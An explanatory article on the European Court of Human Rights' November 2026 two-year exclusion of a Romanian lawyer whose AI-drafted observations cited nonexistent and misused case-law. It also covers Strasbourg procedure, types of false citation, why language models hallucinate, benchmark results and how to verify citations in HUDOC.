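# International courts and AI-fabricated case law after the European Court of Human Rights barred a lawyer in November 2026

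## How cases are argued before international courts

Lawyers before international courts argue largely by citing earlier judgments and asking the judges to decide the new case the same way. Some now draft with generative AI, software that writes text on request. This software sometimes hallucinates, presenting false content as fact. In a legal document, the result may be a fabricated citation, which refers to a judgment or passage that does not exist, or a misused citation, which refers to a real judgment that is irrelevant to the point or contradicts it. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from appearing before it for two years over written arguments that contained both, according to the court's *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026). The harm a false citation does, and who can act against the lawyer, depend a good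 deal on the kind of court.

A permanent international court is set up by treaty and has standing judges, its own staff and its own rules. It hears one case after another. The European Court of Human Rights, which lawyers often call the Strasbourg Court after the city where it sits, is one such court. It hears complaints that one of the 46 member States of the Council of Europe has breached the European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention"), a 1950 treaty.

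An arbitral tribunal is formed to decide a single dispute, and its work ends when it issues its award. The parties choose the arbitrators, or an outside authority does so if a party will not. The Philippines began such a case against China in 2013 over maritime rights in the South China Sea. China refused to take part, so the president of a different court, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, appointed four of the five arbitrators. They issued their final award in July 2016.

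A national court belongs to the legal system of one State. In England and Wales, for instance, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can correct the High Court's decisions, and the barristers and solicitors who argue in the High Court need a licence from a professional regulator.

### A Strasbourg case from start to finish

The *Rules of Court* (2025) govern procedure at the European Court of Human Rights. The current edition took effect on 15 September 2025. Suppose a national court fines a journalist for publishing a leaked document, and she thinks the fine breaches Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression.

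Before applying to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, an applicant must raise the same complaint in the national courts, normally up to the highest one, although she may skip an ineffective remedy, according to the Court's notes for applicants. Lawyers call this the exhaustion of national remedies. Strasbourg judgments already form part of the argument at this stage. *The European Court of Human Rights Questions & Answers for Lawyers* (2023), from the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE), the umbrella body of the continent's lawyers' associations, urges counsel to cite the Court's case-law at every level of the national courts, including the specific paragraphs that interpret the Convention.

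An applicant to the European Court of Human Rights has four months after the final national decision to send her application. She sends it by post, on the Court's form, with copies of the national decisions. The form must state the facts and the alleged violations and explain how she met the admissibility criteria. She may add up to twenty pages of further detail. If she leaves out something essential, the Court will generally not examine the application, and the four-month period keeps running until she submits a complete one.

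The President of the Court then assigns the application to a Section, one of the Court's standing groups of judges. If the papers alone show that a complaint is inadmissible, a single judge normally rejects it, and that decision is final. This filtering is how the Court copes with its long queue of cases. About 53,450 were pending in early 2026, even after an 11% fall in a year, according to the ECHR Blog's *The Court's Annual Report and Opening of the Judicial Year* (2026).

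If the application looks more serious, the President of the Section appoints a Judge Rapporteur. This judge studies the file, prepares reports and drafts, and ordinarily decides which formation should take the case. A Committee of three judges can give judgment if the Court's well-established case-law already answers the question and all three agree. A Chamber of seven judges takes cases that need fuller examination. The journalist's complaint, let us say, raises a question that earlier judgments left open, so it goes to a Chamber.

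Next the Court notifies the respondent State, which until then has had no part in the case, of the application. Strasbourg lawyers call this step "communication". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Apply to the Court*, the parties usually have twelve weeks to explore a friendly settlement. The Registry, the Court's permanent legal and administrative staff, often proposes terms itself, particularly where the case-law is clear. If the parties do not settle, they exchange observations, which are their written arguments on admissibility and the merits. According to the CCBE, the government has twelve weeks to file, and the applicant then usually has six weeks to reply. The applicant's observations must be in English or French unless the President of the Chamber allows another language, and they should answer the Court's specific questions to the parties. The applicant normally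 claims compensation at the same time.

In most cases the parties argue only through that one written exchange. Hearings are rare. When a Chamber holds one, each side generally gets up to thirty minutes, then ten more to reply. Judges therefore seldom question an advocate in person about a judgment she has misdescribed in her observations, so someone has to find the error by checking the documents.

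The seven judges deliberate in private and decide by majority, and none may abstain in the final vote. Their judgment summarises each side's submissions and gives the legal reasons for the outcome, and any judge may attach a separate opinion. The Registrar publishes it on HUDOC, the Court's free public database of its case-law. Either party then has three months to ask for referral to the Grand Chamber of seventeen judges. A panel of five judges reviews these requests and accepts only those that raise a serious question about the Convention or a serious issue of general importance.

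If the journalist wins, the Court declares that the State violated Article 10 and may award her money, but it cannot quash the fine. The State must remedy the violation under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's body of government representatives.

Chamber cases at the European Court of Human Rights take "several years", according to the CCBE, and some cases decided by three-judge Committees are no faster. The applicant in *Zyberi v. Albania* (2026) lodged his case in April 2016 and a Committee gave judgment in January 2026, though one case is little evidence of the average.

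### The President, the Chamber and the Registry

The President of the Court and the President of the Chamber have different roles. The President of the Court directs the Court's work and administration and presides over the Grand Chamber. The judges elect the President for three years, and Mattias Guyomar has held the post since 30 May 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Presidency of the Court*. He does not sit in Chamber cases, except where he is the judge for the State concerned. The President of the Chamber manages the individual case. That judge sets time limits for observations, allows or refuses late documents, and gives outsiders permission to comment.

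The Chamber's seven judges decide the case. They always include the President of the Section and the judge whom the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly elected in respect of the respondent State, so at least one of them should know that State's law first-hand. The others come from the Section by rotation.

The Registry handles much of the work between those decisions. Every letter to or from the Court passes through it. Its staff assist the single judges and, in many cases, draw up the statement of facts and the questions to the parties. Registry officials may attend the judges' deliberations but take no part in them. One official, the Jurisconsult, gives the judges opinions to help keep the Court's case-law consistent.

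The President of the Court also issues practice directions, which tell parties how to conduct proceedings. Rule 32 gives the President this power "notably" for appearance at hearings and the filing of pleadings and other documents, which leaves room for other subjects. A practice direction is much easier to make than a Rule. The President may consult the Bureau (the Court's senior judges) but need not. To amend a Rule, a majority of all the judges must approve the change in plenary session. If the amendment directly concerns the conduct of proceedings, the Registrar must first invite comments from the States, relevant bar associations and organisations that represent applicants.

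Practice directions can cover very mundane matters. The one on written pleadings requires numbered paragraphs and a short summary for any pleading of more than thirty pages, and it still provides for faxes and triplicate copies. Under Rule 38, observations that a party files contrary to a practice direction are left out of the case file unless the President of the Chamber decides otherwise. Practice directions can also affect who appears before the Court. The European Court of Human Rights' *Revised Practice Direction on the Institution of proceedings* (2026), a notice dated 1 July, announced new conditions under which former members of the Registry may represent applicants, with effect from 1 January 2027.

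### What past judgments count for

In a common-law country such as England, precedent is binding. A High Court judge must follow what the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court has decided on the same point of law, even if the judge thinks the higher court was wrong. A lawyer may therefore win an argument by finding a single such ruling.

International courts have no such hierarchy above them, and their past decisions do not bind them in the same way. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague, hears disputes between States. Under Article 59 of its Statute, a decision binds only the parties, and only in that case. An arbitral tribunal is also free to disagree with an earlier one. No article of the Convention requires the Strasbourg Court to follow its own judgments.

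Citations matter no less before the Strasbourg Court. It "usually considers itself bound by its previous interpretations", according to the CCBE, and its case-law also affects how a case proceeds. If a Chamber sees that its answer to a question might be inconsistent with existing case-law, Rule 72 obliges it to hand the case to the Grand Chamber. If the case-law on a question is well established, three judges can decide the case instead of seven, and the Registry is more likely to propose a settlement. Applicants must normally exhaust national remedies, but an earlier finding that a particular national appeal is ineffective may excuse them from trying it.

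Earlier judgments matter even more because much of the Convention is short and general. Article 10 alone does not settle whether a court may fine the journalist for publishing a leaked document, so she has to show how the Court has treated comparable fines. Those judgments may concern her own State or any other that has faced the same issue, and the respondent government will search the same case-law for judgments that support its side. A typical set of observations therefore cites specific paragraphs of many judgments concerning many countries. Each citation is a claim about what the Court has held, and the judges have to be able to rely on it.

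### Who may plead, and who licenses them

*Institution of proceedings* (2003), a practice direction of the European Court of Human Rights, confirms that an applicant can start a case without a lawyer. Once the State has notice of the application, Rule 36 says the applicant should have a representative unless the President of the Chamber decides otherwise. At a hearing, the applicant must have one unless the President makes an exception. An applicant who cannot afford to pay can ask for legal aid, but only after the government has filed its observations or its time for doing so has run out. The CCBE warns that the sums are small.

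Under Rule 36, the representative must be an advocate who is authorised to practise in a Convention State and lives in one, or another person whom the President of the Chamber approves. The two States can be different and neither has to be the respondent, so a Romanian advocate can act against Portugal. The representative must also have an adequate understanding of English or French. The rule does not require an examination in Convention law, a minimum number of years in practice or entry on a Strasbourg register.

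Under Rule 35, an Agent represents the government, and advocates or advisers may assist the Agent. The Agent's office deals with the Court regularly, while an applicant's observations may be written by a single lawyer in a small office who has never had a Strasbourg case before. That lawyer is not necessarily less careful, but may have fewer colleagues to check a draft.

Each international court or tribunal decides who may address it, and no single international bar licenses or disciplines the lawyers who do. The ECHR Blog's *New Podcast Episode 'Lawyering Before the ECtHR'* (2026) uses the phrase "European Human Rights Bar" for the network of lawyers who bring cases to Strasbourg, but that network is a professional community with no power over its members' licences. The CCBE does not admit or strike off individual lawyers either. In Strasbourg, Rule 36 relies mainly on licences granted by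 national bars, and Rule 44D lets the President of the Court exclude a representative from all its cases in exceptional circumstances. National authorities decide whether that lawyer may go on practising at home.

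## The decision of 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the President of the European Court of Human Rights used Rule 44D to exclude a Romanian lawyer from the Court's cases for two years. The Court announced the decision five days later in a two-page press release. The French version, *Une avocate roumaine interdite pendant deux ans de représenter des requérants* (2026), differs from the English in a few important places. Almost everything publicly known about the case comes from these two texts. Both are summaries written by the Registry, and each carries a notice that it does not bind the Court.

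### What the lawyer filed

The lawyer was one of two representatives in an application before a Chamber. She submitted observations, so the case had already passed the Court's first filter. The Chamber found numerous errors in what she had written about the Court's case-law. In the harsher French wording, her observations were "remplies d'erreurs" (full of errors).

Some of the cases she cited did not exist. Others were genuine judgments or decisions that did not contain the paragraphs she relied on. Besides these fabricated citations, she misused others, including some to case-law that plainly contradicted her point. The Registry introduced these examples with "These included", so there may have been other kinds of error.

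In an imaginary set of observations for the journalist fined over a leaked document, for example, her lawyer might cite a judgment against Portugal that the Court never gave. He might quote paragraph 74 of a real judgment that has only 60 paragraphs. Or he might say that the Court condemned a very similar fine in a real judgment, when the Court had accepted it.

The Romanian lawyer acknowledged that she had used AI tools to draft the observations. She called the mistakes "inaccuracies" and "citation errors". The Chamber faulted her for filing the output without checking it properly. The Registry does not report that the Chamber objected to her use of AI as such or to her failure to disclose it.

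### From the Chamber's proposal to the President's decision

The Chamber had to put a reasoned proposal to the President of the Court because it could not exclude the lawyer on its own authority. It invited comments on the proposed exclusion from the lawyer, the Romanian Government and the Romanian National Bar Association. The Court then circulated the comments and invited replies, so the lawyer could answer what others had written about her.

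The Chamber also invited the bar association of Iași, a city in north-eastern Romania, to comment, but it did not. The invitation suggests that the lawyer belongs to that bar, although the Court does not say so. There is no public explanation for the bar's silence, which is not evidence of either agreement or protest.

The Registry did not name the respondent State, but the only government mentioned in the release is Romania's, and the Court informed "the Government" of the outcome along with the applicants. If Romania was the respondent, the Chamber was asking the lawyer's opponent whether she should lose the right to appear, which is slightly awkward and makes the chance to reply more than a formality. The releases do not summarize what the Government or the national bar wrote, so it is impossible to tell whether either supported a ban, or a ban of this length.

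After considering the comments, the Chamber proposed a two-year exclusion, and the President approved it. The Registry's release gives only the Chamber's reasons, not any further reasons the President may have had.

### The Chamber's reasoning

The release does not set the argument out as a sequence, but it can be put as five steps.

1. A lawyer has a professional duty to check what she files. The Chamber based this on Romania's Legal Profession Act (Law no. 51/1995), the rules governing the profession and the Court's own case-law. Lawyers must act as reasonably competent professionals and, before the Court, must show "a high level of professional prudence". For a lawyer who drafts with AI, the Chamber concluded, this means checking all the case-law references and arguments that the tools generate. She must do so independently and carefully, against authoritative sources such as HUDOC, before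 she submits anything. The inclusion of arguments is important. A lawyer could confirm that every judgment on her list exists and still fail in this duty, if she never asked whether the judgments supported the argument built on them. Asking another chatbot to confirm the citations would presumably not be enough either, since a chatbot is hardly an authoritative source.

2. She did not carry out those checks. The lawyer admitted that she had not sufficiently checked all the case-law she cited. The Chamber called this an understatement, because her wording implied that she had made some effort with each reference and that the effort had fallen short. The Chamber found that for certain references she had made no checks whatsoever. It supported this finding by pointing out that many of the errors were repetitive and that a cursory check of HUDOC would easily have exposed them. This is an inference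 from the finished document, and a fairly strong one where a case does not exist: a lawyer who looks for it and finds nothing has every reason to take it out. It is weaker for misused citations, since a quick search would turn up the real judgment and might reassure a careless reader. But the Chamber did not need to show that she had checked nothing at all. Its finding concerned certain references only.

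3. The errors formed a pattern. The lawyer's phrase "citation errors" would fit a wrong date or a mistyped application number, which any lawyer may overlook and which a reader can usually repair. The Chamber found "numerous, repeated, substantive errors rather than isolated citation mistakes". An error is substantive in this sense if it gives the judges a false account of the law. On this basis the Chamber concluded that her conduct fell short of the professional and ethical duties that the Court imposes, and that Romanian law contains as well.

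4. Her conduct harmed the administration of justice. The Court had to spend considerable time verifying the observations, start proceedings under Rule 44D and correspond at length with the others involved. The Chamber regarded this work as incompatible with the Court's real functions under the Convention. Two of these three costs arose only because the Chamber chose to pursue an exclusion, so they are a slightly odd measure of the harm that the false citations did. The time spent on verification is the better evidence. With tens of thousands of applications pending, staff or judges who search for a judgment that was never given are not working on somebody else's case. The release contains no finding that the false citations misled the judges or changed the outcome of any case, and the Chamber evidently did not think it needed one.

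5. The circumstances were exceptional. The Chamber concluded, "all things considered", that her conduct met the threshold in Rule 44D.

The release does not indicate how much weight the Chamber gave to each consideration or why it settled on two years. A lawyer who filed two invented cases and apologised at once could not tell from it whether she risked exclusion, and neither could one who filed thirty misused citations but no fabricated ones. The Chamber barred the lawyer without any reported finding that she intended to deceive the Court. Serious and repeated carelessness was apparently enough, though her attempt to play down the errors may have counted against her.

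### What the exclusion covers

The European Court of Human Rights' English and French releases describe the scope of the ban differently. According to the English text, the lawyer may not represent or otherwise assist "litigants before the Court" for two years. The French text expressly extends the ban to both pending applications and future cases.

The difference matters to any other clients she may have in Strasbourg. Suppose she lodged an application for someone in 2024 and the Court has only now asked for observations. The French wording clearly bars her from writing them. The English wording does too on its ordinary meaning, because a person with a pending application is already a litigant, but a client would have to work that out.

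The English text is broader on another point. "Litigants" can include a government, whereas the French "requérants" means applicants. Read literally, the French text would leave her free to assist a respondent government, though probably no one intended this. The English title also refers only to applicants, while the English summary of Rule 44D refers to representing or assisting "a party". Neither release is binding, so the wording of the decision would have to settle the question.

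The ban on assistance covers more than signing documents or speaking at a hearing. In its natural sense, it would also stop her from drafting observations for a colleague to file, though the Court would find that difficult to detect. If the two years run from the date of the decision, they end in November 2028, when some Chamber cases now pending may still be undecided. The decision expressly leaves open the possibility that she could recover her rights of representation under Rule 44D § 3.

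### The applicants and their other representative

The exclusion applies to only one of the applicants' two representatives, so they still have a lawyer. A client whom the excluded lawyer represents alone in another pending case would need to appoint someone else or ask the President of the Chamber for permission to continue without a representative.

The Registry attributes the faulty observations to the excluded lawyer and reports no criticism of her colleague. It is unclear whether the colleague read them before filing, or whether the Chamber looked into this. When two lawyers share a case, one often relies on the other's draft, and it would be useful to know how far the Chamber thinks the duty to verify extends to the lawyer who did not write it.

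The releases mention no penalty for the applicants, and their complaint may be sound even though the case-law cited for it was false. They may still have been disadvantaged, because their observations contained unsupported arguments. The Registry has not said whether the Chamber allowed the remaining representative to file a corrected version, whether it disregarded the false passages, or whether the exclusion proceedings delayed the case.

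### What the Court has left out

According to the French release, the Court served the lawyer with a "décision motivée" (a decision with reasons), so a fuller text than the press release exists. The Court did not reproduce that text in either release or promise there to publish it. The Court also informed the applicants, the Government and both bar associations of the decision, but it is unclear from the releases whether they received the full reasons.

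The Court did not name the lawyer. Codruț (2026), in *CEDO anunță că a interzis pentru doi ani un avocat român*, reported a name in the conditional and attributed it to another Romanian news outlet. Without confirmation from the Court, that is not enough to identify anyone. One argument for anonymity is that publicity could damage a lawyer's practice at home far more than a two-year exclusion from Strasbourg. But anonymity also means that prospective clients cannot learn from the Court's announcement whether the lawyer they are about to instruct is the one it has excluded.

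The releases also omit the name and number of the case, the date of the observations, the number of false citations and the AI tools that produced them. The tools are probably the least important omission, because the Chamber's reasoning would apply equally to a free chatbot and an expensive legal research product. In both cases the lawyer has to check the result. The false citations would be more instructive, because advocates often stretch precedents and it is not always obvious when a bold argument becomes a misused citation. If the Court published even a few of them beside the genuine case-law, other lawyers could see what it regards as a plain contradiction and what it might forgive as an optimistic reading.

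### Reaction in Romania and in the legal press

The ban does not automatically end the lawyer's right to practise in Romania, as Hodea (2026) pointed out in *O avocată din România, interzisă doi ani la CEDO din cauza AI-ului* the day after the announcement. Unless the Romanian authorities decide otherwise, she may still argue Convention points before Romanian judges and cite Strasbourg judgments to them. The Chamber's view that her conduct breached duties found in Romanian law would be awkward for her in disciplinary proceedings, but the Chamber was interpreting the rules of a Romanian profession, and the bar would have to reach its own conclusion.

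Hodea's report mentions no disciplinary step, public reply from the lawyer or reaction from the national or Iași bar. It appeared too early for these omissions to mean much, and a bar can open a file without announcing it. The lawyer's side is therefore known only from the few words the Registry quoted.

In October 2026, the national bar publicly argued that an answer from an AI system does not in itself offer the guarantees of the legal profession, according to *Uniunea Barourilor* (2026), a report by the national news agency AGERPRES. The Strasbourg case is an uncomfortable example for that argument, because a lawyer's involvement protects the client only if the lawyer checks the AI output. The applicants had two lawyers, and unchecked output still reached the Court.

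The bar has also proposed amendments to Law no. 51/1995, the statute on which the Chamber relied. According to Capital's *UNBR propune actualizarea Legii profesiei de avocat*, the bar wants citizens to know who is providing their legal services and who is responsible for them. This proposal also predates the decision, so it doesn't show how the bar sees this case.

Early coverage in the legal press abroad mostly retold the release. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) relied on an account in the English *Law Society Gazette*. *Вигадані ШІ рішення коштували адвокату права виступати в ЄСПЛ* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, drew directly on the release. These articles agree on the facts, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation because they all rely on the same two-page release. Neither discusses whether the two-year ban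 was proportionate or whether the Court should publish its reasons.

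## Kinds of false citation and how each is detected

Strasbourg judgments cite earlier cases in a fixed form. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Axel Springer AG v. Germany [GC], no. 39954/08", where "[GC]" stands for the Grand Chamber and the number identifies the application. Lawyers normally add "§" and the number of the paragraph they rely on. A reader can then check whether the case exists, whether the paragraph exists, and whether the paragraph supports the lawyer's point.

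### Four kinds of error

Some false citations refer to a judgment that does not exist. For example, *Delorme-Vasseur v. France*, no. 97412/16, § 58, is invented but looks exactly like a real reference. Other false citations combine details from two real cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a lawyer in Pennsylvania who gave the name of one case and the database number of an unrelated case from New York.

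A fabricated citation can also attribute an invented paragraph to a real judgment. It may give a paragraph number higher than the judgment's last, or quote words that the Court never wrote. Searching for the case name won't expose it, because the case is real.

A misused citation gives a correct reference to a real judgment and paragraph, but the judgment does not support the point. Someone has to read the judgment to find this out.

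An ordinary slip is a typing or copying mistake in a reference to a real case that does support the point. Liu and colleagues found more than ten of these in US appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One brief had "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and another gave volume 624 of a law report instead of 642. The argument still stands once such a mistake is corrected, but an invented case has no correct reference.

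A single wrong paragraph number can be hard to classify. "§ 74" might be a slip for "§ 47", or a chatbot might have made it up. Ten such errors in one document are much harder to explain as typing mistakes.

Misuse, which means citing a real authority for a proposition it does not support, is common. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court matters that involve AI hallucinations. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, it lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 matters by October 2026, and that 933 of them (42%) involved misuse. The true share may well be higher, since the database can only include errors that somebody noticed, and misused citations are the hardest to notice.

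### Why language models invent case-law

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. It does not look anything up unless its makers connect it to a search tool. It can often cite a famous judgment correctly without one, because the correct name and number appear together so often in the training text. Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models had memorised Strasbourg cases, especially the much-discussed ones.

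The model has seen far less text about an obscure point, but it has still learned the form of a citation: a surname, "v.", a State, "no.", some digits, a slash and a two-digit year. It can easily fill in each part plausibly, and nothing checks the result against a list of real judgments. An invented paragraph reference probably arises in much the same way, because the model may have seen a well-known case name thousands of times but hardly ever the paragraph number for a particular point. Misuse needs only a loose association, as when the model cites a case about journalists for a sentence about journalists, whatever the Court decided.

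This does not explain why a model fails to leave a gap when it is unsure. Demir summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and testing reward guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns zero, so guessing is always better. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 90% for a nine-point penalty. Many of the tests that shape models have no penalty for wrong answers, although a lawyer's penalty for a false citation is steep.

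The results in *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) fit this account. The study tested 21 models, without search, on identifying the authorities that US courts had cited in real opinions. None scored above 7 out of 100, though the scoring was strict, since a real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court did not cite it. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific authority. Instructing the models to admit uncertainty prevented some confident inventions but did not make the citations more accurate.

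Veronika Fikfak, a professor of international law at University College London, expects more hallucinations in areas of Strasbourg law with less case-law. She pointed out in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026) that the Court has decided only a handful of cases on slavery and forced labour. Her expectation is plausible given what models memorise, but she offered no measurements for Strasbourg.

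### What a case database changes

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of legal documents and the model writes its answer from the passages found. Some vendors promised "hallucination-free" citations on this basis, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. Stanford researchers then tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, using a method they had registered in advance. *Hallucination-Free* (2025), first released in 2024, reports that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. General-purpose models of that period did so on at least 58% of queries, according to Demir, so search helped a lot. These percentages count faulty answers, so they don't show what share of citations were false.

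Search can fail in several ways, one of which is that the model doesn't use it. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai statutes with a search tool available and found that the rate of invented sections depended on whether the models searched. The 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero. Some small models that rarely or never searched invented about a fifth of the sections they cited.

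The right case may also be missing from the results. Demir tested this with passages from US court opinions, each citing a case whose holding (the legal point it decided) was blanked out. A model had to choose the missing holding from a list or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest current models might do better.

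A model can misreport what a court decided even when it has the right judgment in front of it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York appeal decisions and asked whether the text supported each of 3,396 statements. The best model was right 97% of the time. Across all seven, the models accepted 15.4% of the statements that had no basis in the text and 4.3% of those that the text contradicted. Some of the accepted statements were correct as general law but were not made by the court, so a lawyer who relies on one may state the law correctly and still misuse the citation.

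### Error rates since the Stanford test

Liu and colleagues ran the most useful tests for invented cases. They gave eight versions of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025, 92 drafting requests modelled on real filings that had contained hallucinations. The models produced over 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked each one up in the databases CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% of the citations from the earliest versions were false. The rate fell to 1.23% in a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o and then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. These are minimum figures because the researchers counted only cases that did not exist and names that did not match their references, and left out misused citations.

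Small percentages add up over a whole document. If each citation has the same independent chance *r* of being false, the chance of at least one false citation among 40 is 1 − (1 − *r*)^40, or about 39% at the GPT-4o rate and 93% at the GPT-5.1 rate. These estimates are crude because real errors probably cluster in the obscure parts of an argument, but a low rate per citation is no reason for a lawyer to skip the check. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

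The latest results on statutes are better. In *NitiBench+*, from November 2026, the best models almost never invented a section, even when working from memory. Among weaker models, GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1%. Of the 19,815 invented citations across all 33 models, 16,209 named a law that is not in the statute book, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law. However, statutes may be easier to memorise than tens of thousands of judgments, because a country's statutes are a fairly stable set with numbered sections.

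Accuracy in legal research has improved too. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 US research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The test did not include the market leaders. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reported that the AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers who served as a baseline, though the lawyers did better by nine percentage points on the more complex questions. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) noted that Vals did not test the drafting of pleadings or formatted citations. The results are therefore of little use for estimating how many false citations would appear in a set of observations.

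All these figures concern national law. Raina and colleagues used 30 Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression, but they gave the model the Court's own list of references and asked it to put them in the right places. This avoids the problem of invented cases, so the study does not measure how often they occur.

### Checking a real judgment in HUDOC

*Xavier Lucas v. France* is a real judgment about a digital filing system. A draft might cite it, with application number 15567/20 and the date 9 June 2022, for the proposition that a court can breach the Convention by rejecting a paper filing when the official website could not properly accept the document.

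The lawyer starts by typing the application number into HUDOC. This is safer than searching by name, because the name differs between languages and is "Xavier Lucas c. France" in the French text. She finds a Chamber judgment with the same name, number and date, under HUDOC item number 001-217615, so the case exists. If she had found nothing, she would have checked for a mistyped digit before calling the case invented. A publication delay probably wouldn't explain a missing judgment, because the Registry puts judgments on HUDOC the day the Court delivers them, according to a Registry official's paper in the Council of Europe compilation.

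Next she opens the judgment and looks for the paragraph that the draft cites. A reference to § 400 of *Xavier Lucas* would be invented, because the judgment is twelve printed pages long, far too short for 400 numbered paragraphs. If the paragraph exists, she must check whose view it contains, because it may only summarise the losing government's case.

Then she reads it, along with enough of the judgment to understand it, and finds that the judgment supports the proposition. Mr Lucas wanted to have an arbitral award set aside, and French rules required him to file through a platform called e-barreau. The Court of Appeal accepted his paper application because the online form had no option for that type of case, but the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, disagreed. According to ROL Platform's *The right of access to court has been violated*, the Strasbourg Court held unanimously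 that France had violated Article 6 § 1, which protects access to a court.

The same reference would be a misused citation if the draft had cited it to claim that the Convention forbids compulsory electronic filing. A hurried reader might let this pass because the applicant won a case about electronic filing. But the headnote of *Xavier Lucas c. France* (2022) describes the duty to file electronically as neither unforeseeable nor arbitrary, and adds that digital technology can help the administration of justice. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because applying the duty despite the practical obstacles was excessively formalistic. The citation would be irrelevant if the draft used it to show that a fine for publishing a leaked document breaches Article 10.

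Some uses of a real judgment are arguable. Laurent Pettiti, a Paris lawyer, wrote in the Council of Europe compilation that compulsory electronic communication can, in certain circumstances, obstruct a fair trial through excessive formalism. This is a fair paraphrase of *Xavier Lucas*. He also argued that digital systems should never penalise vulnerable litigants or small law firms. A lawyer can build that argument on the judgment, but should present it as an extension of what the Court decided.

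The Registry also publishes a short English summary of the case, which is a good way to find out what the case is about. Such summaries do not bind the Court (European Court of Human Rights, *Information Note on the Court's case-law*, 2022), so the lawyer still needs to read the judgment.

If it takes one minute to confirm that a case exists, three to find and open the paragraph, and ten to decide whether it supports the point, then the three checks for 40 citations take 40 minutes, 2 hours, and 6 hours 40 minutes, or 9 hours 20 minutes in all. These times are assumptions, and a lawyer who knows the case-law will be faster. Forty citations is also a fairly high number. In the judgments that Raina and colleagues studied, the Court's own reasoning on Article 10 contained 10 to 15 case-law references on average.

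### What software can check

A program that looked up every application number and opened every paragraph would save 2 hours 40 minutes of that total, but someone would still have to do the reading, which is 71% of the work. Several developers are therefore trying to automate the reading too. Charlotin, for example, has built a reference checker called PelAIkan.

Liu and colleagues measured how well AI agents, which can search and open documents by themselves, perform each check. They planted errors in excerpts from real US briefs, added some case summaries written by AI, and gave the agents access to CourtListener and the web. The table shows the share of errors that two of the agents found.

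| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The GPT-5 agent found more errors than Claude Code but raised many more false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong, compared with 76% for Claude Code. The results on page numbers were poor partly because free copies of US judgments often lack the official pagination. This check should be much easier on HUDOC, where judgments are free to read and the paragraph numbers are part of the text. A program without AI could confirm that § 58 exists and search it for a quotation. But if a lawyer translates a sentence from a French judgment into English, an exact search will find no match even when the translation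 is perfect.

A check for existence is also only as reliable as the database it searches. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked the same 400 AI answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of an index of statutes cited by courts. The share of citations that appeared to be hallucinated fell from 15–21% with the sparse version to 0.1–1.1% with a much fuller one. All 54 citations that the sparse index had failed to match were to real provisions. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them. HUDOC is far more complete for Strasbourg judgments, so a failed search there is much stronger evidence of fabrication, but a person should still rule out a simple mistake before accusing anyone of inventing a case.

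The hardest check to automate is whether a real passage supports the point it is cited for. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took genuine citations from US court opinions and briefs and changed either the case or only the page. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the swaps to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the right subject.

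In one example, the claim was about the need to read statements in context, and the substituted page was about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. It invented support in roughly two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. A lawyer who reads only the software's explanation could become more confident in a bad citation. Stricter instructions made the models catch more errors but also reject more good citations.

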